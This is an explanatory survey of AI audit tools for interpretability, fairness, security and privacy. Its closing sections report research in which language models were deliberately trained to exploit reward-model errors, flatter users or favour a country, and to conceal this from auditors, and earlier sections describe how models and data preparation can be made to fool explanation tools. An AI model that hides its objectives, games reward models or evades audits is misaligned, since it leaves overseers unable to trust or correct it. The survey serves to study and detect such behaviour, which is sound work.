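# Tools for auditing AI systems for interpretability, fairness, security and privacy

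## What is an AI audit, and what counts as an audit tool?

An artificial intelligence (AI) audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a stated claim, expectation or standard by someone outside the team that built it. The system may rank job applicants, set prices, order a social media feed or answer questions as a chatbot. Auditors ask whether anyone can explain its decisions, whether it treats some groups worse than others, how well it resists attacks and whether it reveals personal data. An audit tool is any software, dataset, test suite, template or service they use to answer these questions.

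AI auditing grew out of field experiments on discrimination, which social scientists began in the 1960s to see whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. In the usual design, described in Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), two testers who differ in only one trait, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers look for a pattern across many such pairs. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar tests for algorithms. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one of the earliest software audits, which took place before the practice had a name. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from search results in SABRE, the booking system American Airlines developed in 1960, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board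 opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

### Audits, evaluations and ethics guidance

*Auditing AI* (2026), an open-access MIT Press book by Metaxa and ten co-authors, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system, as quoted by Diakopoulos in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026). This definition doesn't specify who does the evaluating. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues require auditors to be independent, meaning "operationally distinct" from the engineers. They also require a specific named target, explicit expectations, and the aim of accountability, meaning that the result should inform a judgement with consequences for the system. Testing a fairness metric on a researcher's own toy model doesn't meet these conditions. Examining an open-source stand-in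 can meet them, as when auditors studied the exam-monitoring product Proctorio through OpenCV, the software underneath it.

Independence separates an audit from a developer's own evaluation. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that the two can involve nearly identical analysis, and that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. A product team and an outsider might run the same test suite and get the same score, but they differ in who chose the system and the questions, and who decides whether to publish the result. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations*, warns that organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would, though it adds that pressure to allow outside scrutiny can make self-examination less rigorous. An "audit" mentioned in a law may be either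 a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

A statement of ethical principles differs from an audit because it sets out aims for developers and contains no finding about any particular system. Ethics tools are the broader class of checklists, principles and other documents that guide developers. Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 toolkits of this kind in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. Ethics tools and audit tools overlap, because an auditor can use a developer's checklist as the standard for an audit.

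### Who carries out an audit

In an internal audit, a separate team inside the company examines the system. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm to do it. An independent auditor has no contract with the company. The AI Now Institute calls internal audits "first-party" and commissioned audits "second-party". Birhane and colleagues instead call every auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. A reader who sees "independent" in an audit report should therefore check who chose and paid the auditor.

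In-house auditors have the best access, and Bogen credits them with catching risks early and leaving records for later scrutiny. A credible outside firm can give customers and regulators some confidence that the company made a reasonable effort. But only auditors whose scope and wording nobody can restrict are likely to raise problems that a company would rather leave alone. This independence has drawbacks, and Birhane and colleagues describe external auditors who struggle to get basic information and who face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Metaxa contrasts this with financial audits, where the company has to hand over its records.

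### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the target model (the model under audit) and see its outputs. This is enough for many tests. For example, an auditor can submit two job applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores, the same method as in the landlord experiments.

White-box access also lets an auditor examine and change the inside of the model. In a neural network, this includes the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs, and the activations, which are intermediate numbers the model computes for each input. The auditor can look for patterns in the activations that accompany a certain behaviour, or alter the weights and observe the effect. Diakopoulos gives the example of testing whether a little further training would remove a chatbot's guardrails, where having the weights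 helps. He also mentions "outside-the-box" information, such as training data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) goes further and includes documentation and system logs in its idea of an auditable system.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the audit reports it analysed omitted crucial context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access the auditor had. Without knowing the type of access, a reader cannot tell whether a clean result means that the auditor examined the system's internals and found no problems or was never able to examine them. The paper proposes that every report state six things: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methodology, the access and other resources, the integrity of the process, and the means of review.

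Even with full access, an auditor needs ground truth, meaning known correct answers to check the findings against. To measure how accurately chatbots describe abortion law, Metaxa's group built a dataset of each US state's rules, including time limits and exceptions, and compared thousands of chatbot answers with it. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont. In many audits no such dataset can exist. In lending, for example, nobody can observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. To test an audit tool, researchers can create ground truth by planting a known flaw in a model, then check whether the tool finds it.

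Many tools are detectors that give each case a score, and their quality is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random case with the problem scores higher than a random case without it, with ties counting half. For example, a detector might give three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random would average 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly would get 1.0.

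A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. For example, if 10 cases in 10,000 are bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

### Four questions for a system

Explainability, or interpretability, is the requirement that people can find out why a system made a particular decision. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, the applicant or a regulator may want the reason. A common kind of explanation tool produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as income or length of employment, contributed to that one output. For language models, whose inputs and outputs are both text, auditors may instead examine the activations, the numerical values the model computes internally as it processes the text.

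Fairness concerns whom the system disadvantages. The law forbids discrimination on protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity, so a fairness tool compares outcomes between groups defined by those attributes. One simple measure, the selection-rate ratio, divides the share of a group that the system selects by the highest share it selects from any group. If a hiring tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. That is below the 0.8 threshold, known as the "four-fifths rule", that some auditors of hiring tools apply.

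Security tools test how an AI system fails when someone attacks it. Ordinary tests sample the inputs the system usually receives, but an attacker looks for the worst one, so security tools use adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. Such an input might be an image with a few altered pixels or a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. When people do the searching, it is usually called red-teaming. Bogen warns that red-teaming can serve two purposes that need different staff. Searching for unforeseen harms calls for a wide range of testers who can choose their own approach, whereas testing one safeguard may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol.

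A privacy audit examines what a system reveals about the people in its training data. A model can leak information about a record without reproducing it. Auditors can measure this leakage through membership inference, in which they try to guess whether a given record was in the training data. If the data came from a clinic's patients, a correct guess discloses that someone was a patient there. Differential privacy limits leakage in advance by placing a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change what the training process produces.

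### The supply of tools

Tools for such questions came after a wave of principles. In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues counted more than 70 documents from the previous three years that recommended principles for AI, and found that these gave developers little practical help. In an early attempt to move from principles to tools, they used 425 sources to fill a grid of five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The largest group was statistical methods for explaining a model after the fact, at the testing stage. Morley and colleagues suspected that explanation attracted so much work partly because it looked like a problem that mathematics could solve. They also found many of the tools hard to use.

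The most detailed count of audit tools comes from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024). In August 2022 they gathered 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government and law-firm reports and existing lists. Targeted searches on Google and the code-sharing site GitHub added 181 by October, and they had added another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. A later version of the survey, which Kun cites, covers 435 tools. The counts below are for the set of 390, but add up to 412 because one tool can serve several stages.

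| Stage of the audit | What the tools help an auditor do | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | AI Incident Database | 43 |
| Standards | Settle what the system should live up to | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Query a model or its data through the operator's own interface | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 12 |
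| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain the system's behaviour | Fairlearn, a fairness library | 116 |
| Communication | Present the results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for consequences | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 13 |

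Standards, transparency, data collection and performance analysis account for 354 of the entries. Harms discovery, communication and advocacy together have 58, about a sixth as many. The imbalance matters because an audit that starts from the wrong harm, or that nobody acts on, achieves little however good its measurements are. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that they often had to adapt tools or build their own. The low figure for communication probably exaggerates the shortage a little, since a written report needs no special software. Still, the survey found no registry where auditors could publish their reports.

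Nearly half the tools are in the standards row, and most of these are documents. Seventy-five are principle statements or similar texts, and 41 are checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools in the row include any code or data. Within performance analysis, 63 tools deal with accuracy and safety, 33 with explainability and 27 with fairness, but there is no separate category for privacy. For-profit companies built 75% of the transparency tools, which give outsiders access on the operator's terms, but only 19% of the tools for collecting data independently.

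These counts don't measure the quality of the tools. The tools are mostly in English and from Western organisations. The search ended in September 2023, so it misses most of the AI agents that now audit other models. Newer work suggests that the gaps remain. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) still find few resources that cover both how a team built a system and what the system does, and few that guide an evaluator through a whole assessment.

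The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a bigger and looser catalogue. It listed 938 tools on 17 July 2025, including courses, template policies and 24 trust marks, which are labels for systems or organisations that meet certain criteria. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) sorted the entries by aim. They found the most tools for transparency, followed by fairness and robustness, and few for explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability. They suggest that explaining a decision or securing a system often takes custom work, which is hard to package as a general library.

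The explainability result seems inconsistent with the earlier surveys. Morley and colleagues found many explanation tools, and Ojewale and colleagues counted more of them than fairness tools. Labelling may partly explain the difference. The OECD lists transparency and explainability as separate aims, and Papademas and colleagues used its labels without recoding the entries, so some tools that help to explain a model may count only towards transparency. Labelling could also partly explain the shortage of security tools, because a library for attacking image classifiers fits under robustness as easily as under digital security.

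## Can explanation tools show why a model made a decision?

LIME and SHAP are the two most widely used tools for explaining a single decision. Neither needs access to the model's internals. They send altered copies of a case to the model, record how the output changes and use those changes to estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one decision. Suppose a bank's model has turned down a loan applicant. LIME creates many altered copies of her application by adding random noise to each feature, and runs the bank's model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, describe this as a search for the linear model g that minimises

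$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the bank's model, x is the application, z is an altered copy and D(x, z) is the distance between them. The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty that grows with the number of features in g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If income has the largest coefficient, it had the most effect on the score among applications like hers, as far as a straight line can capture that effect. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja warn that the explanation may be poor when a case lies close to a complex decision boundary (*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, 2021).

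SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. To find the value for income, one starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and notes how much the score changes when income becomes known. The Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order. For a feature i,

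$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features, S is a set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Most models can't run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions. The number of possible feature sets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP usually estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of those sets. The estimates are therefore somewhat unstable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision for which two random seeds produce different sets of "important" features.

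Several open-source Python libraries implement these methods. The SHAP library computes Shapley values, Captum offers attribution methods for neural networks built in PyTorch, and InterpretML combines explanation tools with models simple enough to read directly. An audit report should give the library's version and settings, since these can affect the result and the amount of computation. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues note in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) that, by default, SHAP makes 500 extra queries to explain one decision and LIME makes 5,000.

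### A worked example

A credit model might use two features, an applicant's income and her postcode. Its score is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.70 with only income known, 0.40 with only postcode known and 0.45 with both known. The features can become known in either order.

| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
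| Postcode first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values sum to −0.05, the difference between her score of 0.45 and the starting point of 0.50. Compared with the average applicant, her postcode lowered the score by more than her income raised it. Postcodes often correlate with ethnicity, so an auditor would have good reason to examine how the model uses them.

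The values don't show what would happen if she moved. The 0.70 is an average over many postcodes. If half of them would give her 0.95 and the other half 0.45, moving might raise her score to 0.95 or leave it unchanged. The values also don't account for the bank's cut-off. If the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.40, she gets the loan, and the −0.175 doesn't affect the decision.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

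An attribution of +0.125 for income doesn't necessarily mean that earning more would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses when the attribution method is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, as they do in the example. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradient (its rate of change) along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem doesn't cover LIME.

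The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline contains some values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of models the user considers possible is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way inside that range and follow a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

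Now take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, for example a score that rises with income and one that falls with it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution value, the set contains a model of each kind with exactly that value. This is possible because SHAP also averages over inputs far from the applicant. Changing the model's behaviour far away can produce any attribution at all without affecting its behaviour nearby. A user who tries to tell the two kinds apart from the attribution alone therefore faces the limit

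sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model of one kind, and specificity the chance of recognising a model of the other, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten neural networks for each. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by varying the feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The tabular networks were small, but I expect the methods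 would do little better on larger ones, which satisfy the theorem's richness assumption more easily.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose fixing the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a score reacts to a feature, an auditor can try random values of the feature within a range δ and check whether the score ever moves by more than ε. This test raises no false alarms, and n queries detect a real reaction with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ, where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ at 5%, ε at 1% and L at 1, five queries give a probability of 92% for a single feature. For ten features together, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray, they calculate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also depends on knowing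 L, which an auditor with black-box access may be unable to check.

### Simpler models and narrower questions

Attributions can still answer some questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether a model's output reacts to a sufficiently small change in a feature, and they note that most attribution methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how simple a model of tabular data has to be for its explanations to be informative, meaning that they let the recipient rule out some pattern of predictions that the decision alone left open. One example is decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree can be of any depth, its SHAP values are never informative, because for any finite set of predictions, some deep tree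 makes those predictions and has the same SHAP values. If the tree is limited to K questions in a row, it has at most 2ᴷ end points, and the SHAP values do restrict what it can predict. The recipient has to know about this limit, so a bank that wants its explanations to count as evidence would have to disclose how complex its model is.

The negative result holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. This matters because practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard the features with small averages, a practice that Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg examine in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). The result is about certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable without ruling them out.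 They also consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead may not be a serious problem. An auditor could likewise use SHAP to decide what to test next, but not to prove that a model ignores ethnicity.

### How recoding a feature changes the result

SHAP values also depend on how the data was prepared. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Virginia census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When the team gave SHAP ages grouped into 12 equal ranges, without changing the model, age fell to fifth place. Grouping can make an unusual value look ordinary. For example, an age of 30 may be rare in a lender's data even though "under 50" is common.

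In other experiments, age moved by up to 20 places. The team grouped the ages before training in these experiments, so it was comparing different models, and part of the shift may reflect a real change in how the model used age.

A company could exploit this to hide discrimination. Without changing the model, Hwang and colleagues searched for age ranges that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. The resulting explanations still agreed with the model's original prediction for at least 88% of people. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. An auditor who receives only the prepared data is unlikely to notice this. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover data preparation, which would require access to the raw records and the code that converts them.

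### Testing a single decision directly

An auditor can easily test whether a protected attribute changed a particular decision by changing only that attribute and rerunning the model, as with the paired job applications. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compares this counterfactual test with an attribution score. As a stand-in for a hiring system, Barach trained a model on US census data and treated an income above $50,000 as the equivalent of advancing a candidate. The model could use sex, race and whether someone was 40 or older. Barach then set these three features to the values of the advantaged groups and scored everyone again, which changed 8% of the decisions. One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 points to 66.3, enough to advance.

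The attribution score was the protected features' share of a decision's total attribution. It detected the decisions that had changed with an AUROC of 0.265, far worse than chance, while the size of the counterfactual shift had an AUROC of 0.963. Barach says the score failed because of the cut-off. Protected features can make up a large share of the attribution for a candidate too far below the cut-off for anything to have helped, and a small share for a candidate near the cut-off whose outcome they decided.

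The comparison favours the counterfactual test because Barach defined a biased decision as one that this test changes. An auditor who can rerun the model can see those decisions directly and doesn't need a detector. The more useful finding is that the attribution share failed. Barach advises against ranking decisions by any kind of attribution, but the study tested only the share, on a model Barach had built, so it doesn't settle how well the plain size of the SHAP values would have worked.

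Counterfactual tests also have limits. When Barach reversed every decision that had changed in the test, the selection-rate ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below 0.8. The model also used education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected attributes and which the test did not vary.

A company can also choose which counterfactual to disclose and leave out one that suggests discrimination. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that she would have been approved if she had a higher income, had ten more years in her job and had asked for a smaller loan, but not that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Günther and colleagues prove that, for complex models, even an honest counterfactual reveals the outcome only for that one altered case and nothing reliable about similar ones, unless it is the closest case with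 a different outcome. Practical search methods don't guarantee finding the closest case. An applicant who raises her income to the stated level but has changed jobs in the meantime could still be turned down.

### Defences against models built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model that looks fair under both tools. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Researchers have tried defences meant only to make deception harder, or at least easier to notice.

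Most defenses against models that deceive explanation tools address the artificial inputs these tools create. SHAP fills in missing features without accounting for how features are related, so in housing data it may combine a very large house with a very low price. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced such inputs with ones from generators that had learned to imitate the training data. This made LIME and SHAP harder to deceive in tests where the deceptive models had access to the same generators.

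Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, tried to detect the deception instead. Their method compares the model's outputs on the tool's artificial inputs with its outputs on similar real cases, and flags the model if they often differ. It then recomputes the explanation without the suspicious inputs. On three datasets, covering reoffending, credit and local crime rates, the method caught every deceptive model without a false alarm. With SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 gave this result. With LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, and in a real audit nobody would know beforehand where to set it.

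Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping each tool would make up for the other's weaknesses. The combination resisted deception somewhat better than either tool alone, but it also became less accurate as the deception improved. They didn't test it against a model designed to fool the combination, which a determined developer would build.

The newest defence, Rule of Thumb by Rawal and colleagues, uses decisions the system has already made instead of artificial inputs. It learns how much knowing each feature's value should change a guess about the decision, and it hides random features during training so that the guesses still work with partial information. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments on deceptive models for lending and criminal justice. Their method ranked the hidden sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment,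 and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of cases in all but one experiment. The method also works on language models that a company offers only through an interface, where auditors can't use tools that read the activations.

Auditors who can't query a system at will can work from its past decisions. They often train a substitute model on the recorded outputs and then explain the substitute. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, and found that substitutes with nearly the same accuracy gave different SHAP results. Their own method identified two factors, whether Amazon owned the brand, which the original audit had also found, and whether Amazon itself was the seller, which the substitutes had missed. This method also fits a model to the records, so its results may depend on that model's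 form.

Rule of Thumb shows what predicts a decision, which isn't always what would change it. For one patient in a diabetes model, it scored age as lowering the predicted risk, while SHAP scored age as raising it. A postcode could score highly just because people who live there tend to have low incomes, even if the model never used postcodes. These scores may be enough to show that rejections differ by ethnicity, but they can't establish that the model relied on ethnicity. The auditor also needs proof that the recorded decisions came from the system in use.

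## Can tools find behaviour that a language model hides?

LIME and SHAP explain a decision the auditor already knows about. With a language model, the auditor may not know what to look for. For example, a model could favour one country's interests in discussions of foreign policy, behave normally otherwise and deny the bias when asked. Most tests of tools for finding such behaviour use models in which researchers have planted it.

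Some tools read or alter the model's activations, which requires white-box access. Others put the model in situations where it is less likely to hide the behaviour.

### Tools that read or change activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token that could come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. This shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer, and they may include a word that the model never writes.

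A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector h as a sum of a few parts:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each d is a direction, called a feature, that the autoencoder learned from a large collection of activations. The numbers a give the strength of each feature, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes what it seems to represent, such as "AI governance and oversight". The auditor gets a list of labels for each token and has to judge which ones matter.

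Steering vectors change a model's activations. To make one, the auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should make its answers more honest. The auditor then compares the steered answer with the normal one.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the target models. The auditor gives the oracle a question and some placeholder tokens, then adds an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

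$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as large as h. The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of guessing the words before or after a passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide information. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle's advantage was smaller (59% against 52%).

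*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's plain-text answer gives no indication of how certain the oracle is. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). An auditor therefore can't treat a "no" from an oracle as proof that something is absent.

Natural-language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first, V, turns an activation into a short description. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

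$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - R(V(h))\bigr\|^2$$

so V learns to write descriptions that carry as much information about h as possible. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be readable, so the team first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, which suggests that the information is in the meaning of the text and not in a hidden code.

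The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a couplet about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several tokens. They could check only claims about the text the model had read. The claims that usually matter to an auditor are about the model's reasoning, and these are much harder to verify.

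### Tools that question the model

Other tools don't need access to the model's activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. These methods can reveal what a model hides because training it to conceal something may affect only its replies as an assistant. They don't require the model's weights, but the auditor must be able to control the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

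An investigator agent is an AI agent that audits another model with a set of tools. Petri, an open-source agent that Anthropic released in October 2025, turns each short "seed" instruction into a multi-turn conversation with the target model. It plays the user and makes up the output of any software the target tries to use. Another model then reads the transcripts and scores them for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The choice of seeds largely determines what Petri can find, and most of the default seeds concern opportunities for sabotage.

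### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Part of a chatbot's training uses scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements of the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude about these errors through made-up documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

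The model also exploited the other five errors. The 52 errors had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly made them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it never to admit this objective.

The teams knew that the model had a problem but not what it was. After a period of open investigation, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could look at a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

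In the fastest team, one researcher succeeded in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until they found one connected to the made-up documents. They then got the full list from those documents. Anthropic later found that a semantic search of the training data, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, worked equally well with the same prompt.

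The autoencoder did better than the semantic search when the starting point was a single odd answer. When the query was an omelette recipe that contained chocolate, the semantic search returned only other recipes. The autoencoder showed that features about reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching these features on and off confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's flaw may not come from a small set of documents that explain it.

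In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an investigator agent in place of the teams. Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural-language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with only other tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help reliably. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

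This was a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. It also had an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have, because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had already found a feature for reward-model errors. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed particular habits of the model but not their common cause.

### AuditBench

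A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviour and had an investigator agent audit each one many times. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and each has one of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

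The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the others on 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. During the audits, every model was told that it was PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models at first disclosed the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts if they were trained on documents and 9% if they were trained on conversations. The team therefore trained the models to conceal it, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained a model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised answers that did, and reduced disclosure to about 2% for the models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and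 two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the implanted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each target model and configuration, more than 11,000 in total.

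In three of the tools, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, sent them to the target and returned all the answers. These "scaffolded" tools did best. Without the second model, the same methods were no better than plain chat.

| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
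| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group of models. The best tools that used activations were activation oracles and a second steering vector, which the team derived from prefilled confessions. Each did better than plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

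These results don't show that questioning a model is always better than examining its internals. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools always returned results for the same 50 prompts, which the agent couldn't change. With a scaffolded tool, the agent could give a hint about what to try next. An agent that could choose its own prompts for the oracle might have learned more from it.

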